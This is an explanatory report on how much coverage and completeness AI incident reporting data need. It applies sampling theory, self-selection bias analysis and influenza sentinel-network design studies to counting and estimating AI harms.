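# Coverage and completeness requirements for AI incident reporting data

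## What coverage and completeness of incident data mean

AI incident reporting is the collection of accounts of events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm or nearly does. Journalists report a crash or a fraud, and volunteers add the story to a public database. Companies notify a regulator because the law requires it. Users, patients and employees complain to whoever will accept a complaint. The total number of accounts eventually appears in policy papers and insurance models as a measure of how dangerous AI has become.

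A total count of AI incidents is hard to interpret without knowing who reports them, what share of incidents those people report, and how much AI use the incidents came from. Epidemiologists, criminologists and road-safety researchers faced the same problem long before anyone counted AI incidents, and most of the terms used to describe it come from their fields.

### What counts as an incident

The two definitions that most databases borrow differ on whether near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, count as incidents. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the way people built or used an AI system or from a malfunction in it. The harm may be to people's health,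 to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. The paper calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard", and it classes near misses as hazards.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that contributors and editors fill mostly from news articles, counts some events as incidents that the OECD calls hazards. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. If a factory robot swings dangerously until a worker cuts the power, for example, the event is an incident under the database's definition and a hazard under the OECD's. If the robot detects its own fault and stops, Atherton and McGregor would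 usually not record a near harm, because they require an outside intervention and do not count a safeguard that worked as designed. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as incidents. The laws that now require some AI developers to report have narrower triggers.

Even when everyone agrees that harm occurred, it can be hard to decide how many incidents to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether a model that fails in the same way for many people, or in many separate deployments, has caused one incident or many. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through software tools), gives a malware campaign one record regardless of the number of victims. A register that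 counted each victim separately could record thousands of incidents for the same campaign.

### Sites, coverage and completeness

A reporting site is any unit that sends in reports: a company, a hospital, a police agency. Coverage is the share of the relevant sites, population or AI use that falls under the reporting system, and density is the number of sites per unit of population, of sites or of use. The choice of unit matters a good deal. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals in a country of ten million people use AI to read scans, and that 50 of them report incidents. Coverage is 5% by hospitals. If the 50 are large and handle 40% of all the scans that AI reads, coverage is 40% by use. Density is five sites per million people either way. (Wei and Heim use "coverage" in a looser sense, for the range of people from whom a system invites reports.)

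Case completeness is the share of reportable incidents at covered sites that somebody reports, and field completeness is the share of required items that staff fill in on the report forms. If 200 reportable incidents happen at those 50 hospitals in a year and staff report 60, case completeness is 30%. If each form has ten required items and staff fill in 480 of the 600, field completeness is 80%. In its 2001 guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance, the US public health agency CDC calls the proportion of cases that a system detects its "sensitivity", and recommends the percentage of blank or "unknown" answers as an easy measure of data quality. A system can do well on one kind of completeness and badly on the other, because even 60 fully completed forms would contain no information about the 140 unreported incidents.

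Exposure is the amount of AI use in which an incident could have occurred, such as the number of miles driven, scans read, or conversations held. It is the denominator of any incident rate.

### A raw count is a product

These quantities fit together in one line:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × coverage × case completeness

The number of incidents that happen is exposure times harm per unit of exposure. Multiplying that number by coverage, taken here as the share of use at sites in the reporting system, gives the number of incidents at those sites. Multiplying again by case completeness, the share of those incidents that are reported, gives the number reported. This calculation is exact only if covered and uncovered sites have the same rate of harm. If careful hospitals join and careless ones stay out, the system may cover half of all use but only a tenth of the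 harm. Duplicates and false alarms raise the count because they add reports without separate incidents.

The following invented figures show a count that doubles from 100 to 200 in three different ways.

| | Uses (millions) | Harms per million uses | Coverage | Case completeness | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 10 | 50% | 20% | 100 |
| Year 2: far more use, safer system | 400 | 5 | 50% | 20% | 200 |
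| Year 2: same use, more dangerous system | 100 | 20 | 50% | 20% | 200 |
| Year 2: nothing changes except diligence in reporting | 100 | 10 | 50% | 40% | 200 |

For the safer system, harm per use halved, but the incident count still doubled because use grew fourfold. The two totals alone give one equation with four unknowns, which isn't enough to tell whether the system became safer.

Published incident counts are easy to mistake for rates of harm. Under a heading about the acceleration of documented harm, *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, for 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It treats the increase as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety assurance. The count grew 2.4-fold, but it doesn't show whether harm per use rose or fell in those years.

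Dividing incident counts by usage gives a very different picture. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author is from an AI insurance company, builds an incident index from public incident records, lawsuits and two developers' disclosures, and a usage index from user numbers, message volumes, computing volumes and business spending. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose 3.77-fold and the usage index 19.26-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell to about a fifth of its 2023 level. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that the most capable AI systems are becoming more reliable per unit of use. That may well be right, but the ratio would fall just as much if safety had not improved and the share of incidents recorded had dropped to a fifth of its former level. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the extra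 press attention AI now gets. Their incident index also includes harms that companies prevented, such as misuse that ended in a banned account.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a somewhat firmer answer to a narrower question: how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users who sought support. The number of conversations in which users sought this support rose from an estimated 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and the number with a bad response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Conversations with a bad response therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while use tripled, and their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

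The public databases do not show that. Matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor of news reports. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and stories about general trends from the OECD matches, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Their own estimate is also uncertain because it applies figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot. When they simulated the uncertainty, 59% of the weight fell on growing use with falling harm per use, 10% on rising harm per use, and the rest on no clear conclusion.

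### Six filters between an incident and a record

Case completeness depends on several people, because an incident has to get past each of them before it is counted. Mengesha and colleagues describe the process of entering a public database as a funnel of six filters. The table gives illustrative pass rates for each filter in two cases similar to ones they discuss: a fatal self-driving car crash, and a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises people from certain postcodes.

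| Filter | What has to happen | Fatal crash | Biased credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 95% | 30% |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 90% | 20% |
| Recording | A record comes into being and survives | 95% | 50% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 90% | 20% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 90% | 50% |
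| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 95% | 80% |
| All six | | 62.5% | 0.24% |

Each rate applies to the incidents that got through the filter before it, so the rates multiply. Six filters that each let 80% through leave only 26% of incidents at the end. Losses that differ by type of incident also distort the proportions in the database. If 1,000 crashes and 100,000 unfair credit decisions happened, the database would hold 625 crashes and 240 credit cases, and a reader would conclude that crashes were more common.

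A legal duty to report mainly affects the middle rows of the table. If recording, disclosure and capture all rose to 100% for the credit cases, the overall rate would increase twentyfold, from 0.24% to 4.8%. About 19 in 20 incidents would still be missed, nearly all because nobody noticed the harm or traced it to the software. Detection can be weak even inside technology companies. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure excludes failures that both people and monitors missed.

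### Three uses of a count

The coverage and completeness an agency needs depend on what the data are for. An agency that wants to notice a new kind of failure can tolerate a low count, because one well-described report may be enough. If 50 incidents of the new kind occur and each independently has a 5% chance of reaching the agency, the chance that it learns of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But if the failure occurs only at sites outside the reporting system, the chance is zero. For this purpose, variety among the sites therefore matters more than their number. Field completeness also matters more than case completeness, because an analyst has to know which system was involved and what it did.

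A count that misses most incidents can still show a trend if it keeps missing the same share. CDC accepts low sensitivity for this purpose as long as it stays reasonably constant over time. News-based counts have trouble meeting this condition. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded as many as 22. The two series were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and shifting them by up to six months to allow for slow news coverage still did not make them match. Measuring a trend in risk also requires data on exposure, such as miles driven. Over the four years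 with mileage data, Abraham and colleagues found that the incident count was flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

Estimating a total or a rate is the most demanding use of the data, because it requires knowing what share of incidents the system catches, not just that the share is constant. A hundred reports mean 1,000 incidents if the system catches 10% of them and 5,000 if it catches 2%. A rate also needs a measure of exposure for the same places and period as the reports, so a developer's worldwide user numbers are a poor denominator for incidents in one country. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against turning their database's counts into comparative safety rates without a defensible denominator. *The Agent Incident Registry* rules out any estimate of incidence or prevalence from its counts. Those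 counts depend on who publishes, and one independent research site supplies the largest block of records.

### Which organisations could be reporting sites

In influenza surveillance a site is typically a doctor's practice, and in crime statistics a police agency. AI has no such obvious unit.

Developers, the organisations that build AI models or systems, are the most concentrated group. Only a handful work at the frontier, and according to Trout and colleagues, three providers of general-purpose models account for more than 80% of deployments. Three sites could therefore give very high coverage by use at a density close to zero. A developer can study what its model produced but often cannot see what happened to the person afterwards, and it sees even less when another company has built the model into a product. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident are scattered among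 cloud providers, partner companies and downstream applications, and that no single organisation sees them all.

Deployers are the organisations that use AI systems, such as banks, schools, hospitals and employers, and they number at least in the thousands. They are closer to the people affected, but they have reputations to protect and may not be able to tell a fault in the model from a fault in their own procedures. Mengesha and colleagues note that, for most types of harm, data on deployment and use either do not exist or are not public. This makes it hard to work out the coverage of any group of deployers.

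Harm also surfaces in emergency rooms, courts and police stations, whoever caused it, and these sources do not depend on a company's willingness to report. Their weakness is attribution, since a doctor who treats an overdose may never learn that a chatbot suggested the dose. For some harms, they are nearly the only source. Self-driving cars belong to a few companies with identifiable fleets and government permits, but Abraham and colleagues point out that people have copied deepfake software thousands of times and that its users are often anonymous. Regulators cannot enrol those users as reporting sites, but they can enrol the banks and police forces their victims turn to.

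Older industries combine reports from several kinds of site. Wei and Heim describe pesticide reporting in the United States, which draws on farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments because the harm turns up far from the manufacturer. They also cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most of those reports came through one main channel, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7%. Several sites may report the same event, so someone must match the duplicates, but the overlap can also help indicate how many events are missing from all the lists.

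The question of how many sites a country needs also depends on the kind of site. A rule can cover every frontier developer. But there are thousands of deployers and hospitals, so a regulator may have to include only some of them, and deciding how many are enough is then a sampling problem.

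## Sampling theory: how many reporters a count needs

Suppose a regulator wants to know how many AI incidents happen each year in a country's hospitals but can't make all of them report. It could pick some hospitals at random, average their incident counts, and multiply by the number of hospitals in the country. The result would be somewhat wrong, because the average depends on which hospitals were picked. The likely error depends mainly on how many hospitals report and how much their counts differ.

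### From precision to a number of sites

The coefficient of variation (CV) measures how much incident counts vary between sites. It is the standard deviation of the sites' counts divided by their mean. If hospitals average ten incidents a year with a standard deviation of eight, the CV is 0.8. The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from chance in which sites are sampled. Dividing it by the estimate gives the standard error rate, *e*. If *e* is 10%, an estimate of 1,000 incidents has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 800 to 1,200.

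For *n* sites drawn at random from a very large number, *e* equals CV/√*n*. Solving for the number of sites gives

n₀ = (CV / e)²

With a CV of 0.8 and a target of 10%, n₀ is (0.8/0.1)², or 64 sites. A target of 5% would require four times as many, 256.

A country with few sites can manage with fewer than 64. The regulator knows the incidents at the sampled sites and has to estimate only the rest, so the uncertainty shrinks as the sample approaches the whole. For *N* sites in all, the exact relation is e² = CV² × (1/n − 1/N), which rearranges to

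n = n₀ / (1 + n₀/N)

Statistics Canada's manual for survey designers, *Survey Methods and Practices*, includes the same correction. In *Number of Sentinel Medical Institutions Needed for Estimating Prefectural Incidence*, Hashimoto, Kawado and colleagues (2014) applied a similar calculation to influenza reporting in Japan. Their median CV for hospital paediatric departments was 79%, so 0.8 is a reasonable value for a medical count.

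| Sites in the jurisdiction | Sites needed (CV 0.8, e 10%) | Share of all sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 50 | 28 | 56% |
| 100 | 39 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 64 | 0.06% |

Precision depends mostly on the number of sites that report and very little on the fraction, so small jurisdictions need a larger share of their sites to report. A rule such as "5% of hospitals must report" would give a large country far more sites than it needs and a small one far too few. In a country with 100 hospitals, five would report, and the standard error would be about 35%.

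By the same arithmetic, separate local estimates need far more reporters than one national estimate. A federation of ten states, each with 100 hospitals, needs a sample of about 60 hospitals for a national figure. If every state wants its own figure at the same precision, each needs 39 hospitals, for a total of 390. For very small populations, the required sample is so close to the whole population that, as Statistics Canada notes, agencies often conduct a census instead.

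### Why the real number is usually higher

The required sample size depends on the CV, which a regulator doesn't know in advance. Survey designers take it from an earlier survey or a pilot, or assume a high value to be safe. A high value would be sensible for AI incidents, because one hospital may use AI for every scan and another for almost nothing. With a CV of 2, n₀ rises from 64 to 400, and a jurisdiction with 100 sites needs 80 of them to report.

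A sample also has to be larger when its sites resemble each other. If the regulator draws whole hospital chains, and each chain runs the same diagnostic software, the tenth hospital in a chain adds little to what the first nine showed. Designers allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a "design effect". For clustered samples without earlier data, Statistics Canada suggests a design effect of at least 2, and says it can be as high as 6 or 7 for highly clustered designs. With a design effect of 2, the 60 sites out of 1,000 become 120. If only three-quarters of those asked will answer, the regulator has to ask 160. This adjustment for non-response works only if the sites that don't answer resemble those that do.

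A random draw also requires a list to draw from. Statistics agencies have such lists for businesses in general. Hidiroglou (2025), in *Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada*, describes a register that the agency builds from payroll, sales tax and income tax records and classifies by industry, region and size. A regulator would still have to find out which of the businesses use AI. Those that don't add zeros to the sample, which raises the CV. Hidiroglou deals with the same problem for closed businesses that the register still lists as active. If only 30% of listed businesses use AI, and the CV among those is 0.8, the required sample rises from 64 businesses to 447, of which about 134 would be AI users.

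### Rare events and zeros

Serious incidents may be so rare that most sites have none in a given year. If they occur independently, at an average of *m* per site, the variance of the counts equals their mean and the CV is 1/√m. Putting this into the formula gives n₀ = 1/(m × e²). The regulator should expect to see n₀ × m, or 1/e², incidents across the n₀ sites.

A count needs 100 incidents to reach a 10% relative standard error, however rare the incidents are. If a typical site has one incident in ten years, collecting 100 takes about 1,000 site-years (a site-year is one site reporting for one year). If sites also differ in their underlying risk, the requirement rises, because these differences add to the random variation in each site's count. The coefficient of variation (CV) of counts across sites is then given by CV² = 1/m + c², where *m* is the mean number of incidents per site and *c*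 is the CV of the underlying risks. With *c* at 0.8 and half an incident per site per year, a one-year count needs 264 sites (n₀), which would report about 132 incidents.

A small count is a weak basis for judging risk even when every site reports. If all the sites in a country report a total of 25 incidents, the regulator knows exactly how many happened, but the standard error for estimating the underlying risk is √25 = 5, or 20%. A rise to 35 the next year could easily be chance. CDC gives the same caution about US death statistics, which vary at random even though the counts are complete. This variation matters when the number of deaths is small, "perhaps fewer than 100".

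Even when no incidents are observed, the regulator can put an upper limit on the rate. If the true chance of an incident is *p* per site-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* site-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a drug safety study, used the rule to calculate that seeing no liver problems among 1,250 patients would be consistent with a true rate of up to 2.4 per 1,000.

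For AI incidents the ceiling can be high. Suppose 60 randomly chosen sites out of 1,000 each send in a nil return, a report stating that no incident occurred that year. The rate could still be 5 per 100 sites, or up to 50 incidents across the jurisdiction. This ceiling holds only if staff at the 60 sites would have reported any incident that happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for samples above 30, also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked. If staff report only one incident in five, the ceiling rises fivefold, to about 250 incidents. A site that sends nothing can't count towards *n*, because nobody knows whether it had no incidents or its staff lacked the time to fill in the form.

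According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, guidance for drug companies favors the rule of three over spontaneous reporting rates for assigning a frequency to a side effect that never appeared in trials. Because the rule gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, a side effect can end up in a higher frequency category than it should.

### Noticing a new kind of failure

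It takes far fewer sites to notice that a problem exists than to measure it. As in the earlier example of 50 incidents that might each reach an agency, the chances of a miss multiply. With *k* reporters who each have an independent chance *p* of noticing a failure and reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If *p* is 10%, five reporters give a 41% chance of at least one report, ten give 65% and 29 give 95%. When *p* is small, reaching 95% takes about 3/*p* reporters, which is the rule of three solved for the number of reporters. If *p* is only 2%, the regulator needs about 150.

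Detection doesn't require a random sample, and a random one may be a poor choice. A regulator that picks hospitals with good monitoring and heavy AI use might raise *p* from 2% to 10% and so need about 30 sites instead of 150. Those hospitals would give a misleading estimate of the national rate, so a network designed for early warning shouldn't be used to estimate that rate unless it also includes a random sample.

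This formula holds only if reporters notice failures independently. Thirty hospitals that each independently notice 10% of failures have a 96% chance of catching any given one. But if all 30 rely on the same vendor's monitoring software, and half of all failures leave no trace in it, each hospital could still notice 10% of failures overall (20% of the visible half) while the network as a whole catches only about 50%. Adding another thousand hospitals with the same software would not help, but adding a single reporter of a different kind, such as a patients' organisation, might.

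### Why more volunteers do not cure self-selection

Everything so far about estimating a total relies on a random draw, which voluntary reports and news-based databases lack.

Suppose 1,000 companies use AI. Half are careful and have four incidents a year each. The other half are careless and have 16 each, so the true average is ten. A voluntary scheme attracts four careful companies for every careless one, so its average is 6.4 incidents whether it has 50 members or 500. The larger membership only narrows the 95% confidence interval, from about 5.1–7.7 to about 6.1–6.7, and neither interval contains the true average. A random sample of 60 companies would have a standard error of about 7.5% of the true average, while the average from the 500 volunteers is 36% too low.

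Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, put this into a general formula. The error of a sample average equals the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. If companies with more incidents are less likely to report, ρ is negative and the sample average is too low. The equation is an algebraic identity that holds for any sample whose recorded values are correct.

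From it Meng derives an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally accurate on average. It is at most

f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

If half of a population reports and ρ is 0.05, the effective sample size is at most 1 × 400 = 400. The United States had roughly 230 million eligible voters in 2016, so at the same ρ, responses from half of them (115 million) would be worth at most 400 random ones. In the example of the careful and careless companies, the scheme with 500 members has a ρ of −0.6 and an effective sample size of about three.

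Population size matters when reporters select themselves, although it hardly matters in random sampling. Random selection brings ρ closer to zero as the population grows, but self-selection does not. In a population of 1,000 companies, even a random draw typically gives a ρ about 0.03 above or below zero, so a ρ of 0.05 does only modest damage, and 500 volunteers would be as informative as about 286 randomly chosen companies. With a hundred million chatbot users, the same ρ would make a sample only as informative as a random sample a tiny fraction of its size. A complaints portal open to every user is therefore a much worse basis for estimating a rate than its volume suggests, though it may be an excellent way to learn about new failures.

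Nobody can calculate ρ from the reports alone, because everyone in the sample reported. Measuring the error requires an outside count, such as an election result. Meng used the 2016 US presidential election and found that, in a large pre-election survey, ρ for stating an intention to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

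### The test on vaccination surveys

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with another outside count, the official number of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One survey collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 per wave, and a panel run by the polling company Ipsos for the news site Axios collected about 1,000.

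By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey overstated vaccination by 17 percentage points, the Census Bureau's survey by 14, and the small panel by 4.2. The panel's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10.

Weighting did not correct the large surveys' estimates. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook survey under-represented them by nearly 20 percentage points even after its adjustments. The Census Bureau did weight by education and race, but its late May estimate was still more than ten points too high. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence, which neither survey adjusted for, contributed to the error. The effective sample size that survey software usually reports would not reveal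 this error because, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains, that older measure reflects the precision lost through unequal weights but leaves out any remaining bias.

Ipsos recruited its panel by postal address and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. The panel's small size does not explain its accuracy, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a survey in India with a median of 25,000 responses was off by an average of 37 points, and that one with 2,700 was still off by an average of 14 points.

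The sharpest disagreement is about trends. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that the data defect correlation doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking change, and that the framework omits errors other than sampling bias. It adds that for some purposes, such as deciding which areas should get resources, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was in the thousands or tens of thousands a week. The objection is fair in principle, because a constant bias cancels out in comparisons between two months or two places. But here the bias grew from a few points in January to double digits in May, so both large surveys also exaggerated the speed of vaccination. Their rankings of the states barely agreed with the official ones in March, though they agreed fairly well by May.

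Bradley and colleagues point out that the bias could have grown even if nobody's willingness to respond had changed. As vaccination came to depend on personal choice instead of eligibility, it may have become more closely correlated with answering surveys. Voluntary AI incident reports could easily fail to show an increase in harm for a similar reason, if AI spread to less careful companies while the companies that already report kept reporting as before.

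Larger samples also make the false confidence worse. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling before the 2024 US presidential election, considers what happens when *f* and ρ stay the same and the sample grows. The gap between estimate and truth, measured in the standard errors a pollster would normally calculate, grows with the square root of the sample size, so it is ten times as large in a sample 100 times the size.

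For AI incidents, even the direction of the bias is uncertain. Companies with many incidents may keep quiet, but careful companies may also look worse because they find and publish more incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in its records, while safeguards that work are seldom reported. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matches 1,901 recorded AI incidents with companies' financial filings, warns that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A regulator can't correct for such biases by collecting more reports of the same kind. It needs a random sample, mandatory reporting, or an independent count that shows how many cases are missing.

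### Why the largest reporters always belong in the count

A purely random sample works badly when a few companies account for much of the total. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI. The ten largest average 500 incidents a year each, with a standard deviation of 200, and the other 990 average five, with a standard deviation of four. The true total is 9,950 incidents a year.

A random sample of 60 companies has a 54% chance of including none of the giants, in which case the estimate would be around 5,000. If the sample includes one, the estimate rises to about 13,250. The CV across all 1,000 companies is nearly 5.4, so the formula gives a sample size of 742 for a relative standard error of 10%.

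The regulator can fix this by including all ten giants and sampling only from the small companies. The giants' incidents then add no sampling error, so the estimate for the small companies can be off by the full 995 incidents permitted. That is 20% of the small companies' total, and a sample of 16 is enough for that margin, so the regulator needs 26 reporters in all instead of 742.

Business statisticians do this routinely. They call the units they always include the "take-all stratum", and Statistics Canada's *Sample design* recommends one for any highly skewed population. All the annual economic surveys covered in the National Academies' *Reengineering the Census Bureau's Annual Economic Surveys* (2018) always include some units because of their size. For AI incidents, size should be measured by the amount of AI use, or by past incidents if those are known, rather than by revenue, because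 a large company may use little AI.

*On the inclusion of large units in simple random sampling* (1979) derives size cutoffs above which units should always be included, for a given target precision. Statistics Canada allows survey designers to leave out very small units, to spare them the work of reporting, and to estimate their contribution with a model. Combining certain and random selection can also work for police agencies. US statisticians chose a sample of 400 agencies for national crime estimates.

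### A census of developers, weighted by use

For the companies that develop the most widely used models, the take-all group is practically the whole population. With five developers and a CV of 0.8, the formula gives 4.6, which rounds up to all five. Developers probably vary much more than that. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, although press attention accounts for some of that concentration.

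Three invented developers show why a missing one can't be replaced by the others.

| Developer | Conversations (millions) | Incidents | Incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 900 | 1 |
| B | 90 | 450 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| All three | 1,000 | 1,550 | 1.55 |

If A doesn't report, two of the three developers still do, but coverage by use drops to 10%. Applying the combined rate of B and C, 6.5 per million, to A's conversations would give an estimate of 5,850 incidents instead of the actual 900. If only C doesn't report, coverage by use is 99%, but the count misses 13% of all incidents. Small developers with high rates of harm can therefore account for a larger share of incidents than of use, and an exemption based only on size would leave those incidents out of the count.

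The table also shows why the rate has to be weighted by exposure. The simple average of the three developers' rates is 8.7 per million, because it gives C's ten million conversations the same weight as A's 900 million. Dividing total incidents by total conversations gives 1.55 per million, the rate across all conversations. A regulator therefore needs each developer's usage figures as well as its incident reports.

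## Simulation and design studies: site numbers for influenza surveillance

Most influenza agencies don't try to count every case. They ask selected clinics and hospitals, known as sentinel sites, to send in weekly numbers on behalf of the rest. Agencies have chosen these sites for decades and kept the reports, so researchers can test a design against real data. They simulate a network with fewer sites, or with sites in other places, and see how many of the recorded cases it would have caught.

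Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers (2012), in *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks*, report that CDC guidelines advised each US state to recruit one regularly reporting provider per 250,000 residents, and at least ten in all. That comes to 12 providers for Iowa, which has about three million people, and about 100 for Texas. Texas had 205 providers in the 2009–2010 season, but only about half of them reported in most weeks, so the number reporting regularly was close to the guideline. The guideline does not specify where the providers should be or what their reports can measure.

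### Placing sites in Iowa

Iowa's influenza surveillance relied on volunteers, who were not spread evenly over the state. Polgreen, Chen and colleagues (2009) found in *Optimizing influenza sentinel surveillance at the state level* that 56% of Iowans lived within 20 miles of one of the 22 sites. Ten well-chosen sites would have covered the same share, and 22 would have covered more than 75%, adding nearly 600,000 people.

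These figures come from the maximal coverage model. A planner sets a radius and looks for the set of sites that has the most people within that radius of a site. Finding the best set takes too long when there are many candidates, so planners usually build one step by step. They start with the site that covers the most people, then keep adding whichever site covers the most people not yet covered. The result always covers at least 63% as many people as the best possible set.

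People who live near a clinic do not always go there when ill, so Fairchild, Polgreen and colleagues (2013), in *How many suffice?*, simulated which patients each site would see. They used two million billing records from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, covering eight influenza seasons from 2000 to 2008. They built networks of different sizes from a list of 117 candidate sites supplied by the Iowa health department, and compared them with the 19 volunteer sites the state had in 2007.

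The maximal coverage model used a radius of a 30-minute drive, so a village 31 minutes from a site counted the same as one three hours away. A second version limited how many people one site could serve, which put several sites in a large city instead of one. The other method, the K-median model, had no radius. It minimised the total distance from every resident to the nearest site, so every extra mile counted.

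To decide where each patient would go, Fairchild and colleagues borrowed the Huff model, which geographers developed to predict where people shop. The chance that patient *i* goes to site *j* is

Hᵢⱼ = Aⱼ^α Dᵢⱼ^−β / Σₖ Aₖ^α Dᵢₖ^−β

*A* is a site's attractiveness, which they estimated from its number of cases in the Medicaid records, and *D* is the driving distance. The sum in the denominator runs over the competing sites. Suppose two equally attractive clinics are 10 and 20 miles away. If β is 2, the nearer one has four times the pull, so the patient has an 80% chance of going there.

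The values that best fitted the Iowa records were much higher, about 18 for α and 20 for β. With these values, the nearer of the two clinics has almost a million times the pull of the other. Both values are close to the search's upper limit of 20, and the fitted model still placed only about half of the patients correctly. The simulation is therefore better at comparing networks than at predicting what share of cases a real network would catch.

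Fairchild and colleagues ran each analysis twice, once with all 30 diagnosis codes that doctors use for influenza-like illness, including codes for coughs and colds, and once with only the three codes for influenza itself.

| | All 30 codes | Influenza codes only |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 2 million | 30,000 |
| Share of cases caught by the 19 volunteer sites | 24.2% | 21.2% |
| Share caught by 19 sites under maximal coverage | 28.5% | 27.9% |
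| Well-placed sites that match the volunteers' share | 17 | 12 |
| Correlation of the volunteers' curve with the true curve | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Well-placed sites that match this correlation | 6 to 11 | 14 |
| Well-placed sites that reach a correlation of 0.9 | 2 | 6 |

For all codes, good placement only reduced the number of sites needed to match the volunteers from 19 to 17. With 19 sites, the K-median model caught 22.2% of cases, fewer than the volunteers did. For the influenza codes, however, the same model needed only 12 sites to match the volunteers. Random networks did much worse on average, catching 13.7% of all-code cases, but they ranged from 5.2% to 28.9%, and the best one did as well as the best algorithm.

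### Timing needs fewer sites than totals

An agency that wants to know when an epidemic starts, peaks and ends needs a case curve with the right shape, but not necessarily the right height. Fairchild and colleagues measured shape by correlating each network's curve with the curve of all cases in the records, so a network that catches a steady 5% of cases gets a perfect correlation.

On that measure, very few sites were enough. With all codes, a single well-placed site reached a correlation of at least 0.67 and two reached 0.9. Placement hardly mattered at the full size of 19 sites, where even random networks averaged 0.97. *How many suffice?* gives three figures for the number of sites that could match the volunteers' timing: about eight in the abstract (stated as 59% fewer sites), six in the text, and 11 in a graph caption. All three are well below the 17 sites needed to match the volunteers'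 share of cases.

The result is less clear for the influenza codes, where matching the volunteers' timing took 14 sites, two more than matching their share of cases. This is partly because the volunteers' correlation was high, at 0.96. Six sites were still enough to reach 0.9. There were also far fewer influenza cases. All 30 codes together produced about 4,800 cases a week across the state, and the influenza codes about 70, so a few sites would often have had no more than a handful between them.

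A high correlation is also easy to get for a disease that returns every winter. Two curves that both rise in December and fall in March will correlate strongly even if one peaks two weeks after the other. Fairchild and colleagues did not define when a season starts or peaks, so a health department can't use their figures to estimate how many days' warning it would lose by closing sites.

A simulation of Brazil's network also supports the general pattern. *Evaluation of the design of the influenza-like illness sentinel surveillance system* drew repeated samples from patients whom doctors had tested for severe respiratory illness between 2014 and 2019. The design called for sites in 64 municipalities and 690 specimens a week. It detected circulating viruses, including those with low circulation, with a sensitivity of about 92%. Its estimates of each virus's prevalence were weaker, and about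 11% of them had an uncertainty of at least 20%.

### Sites that repeat each other

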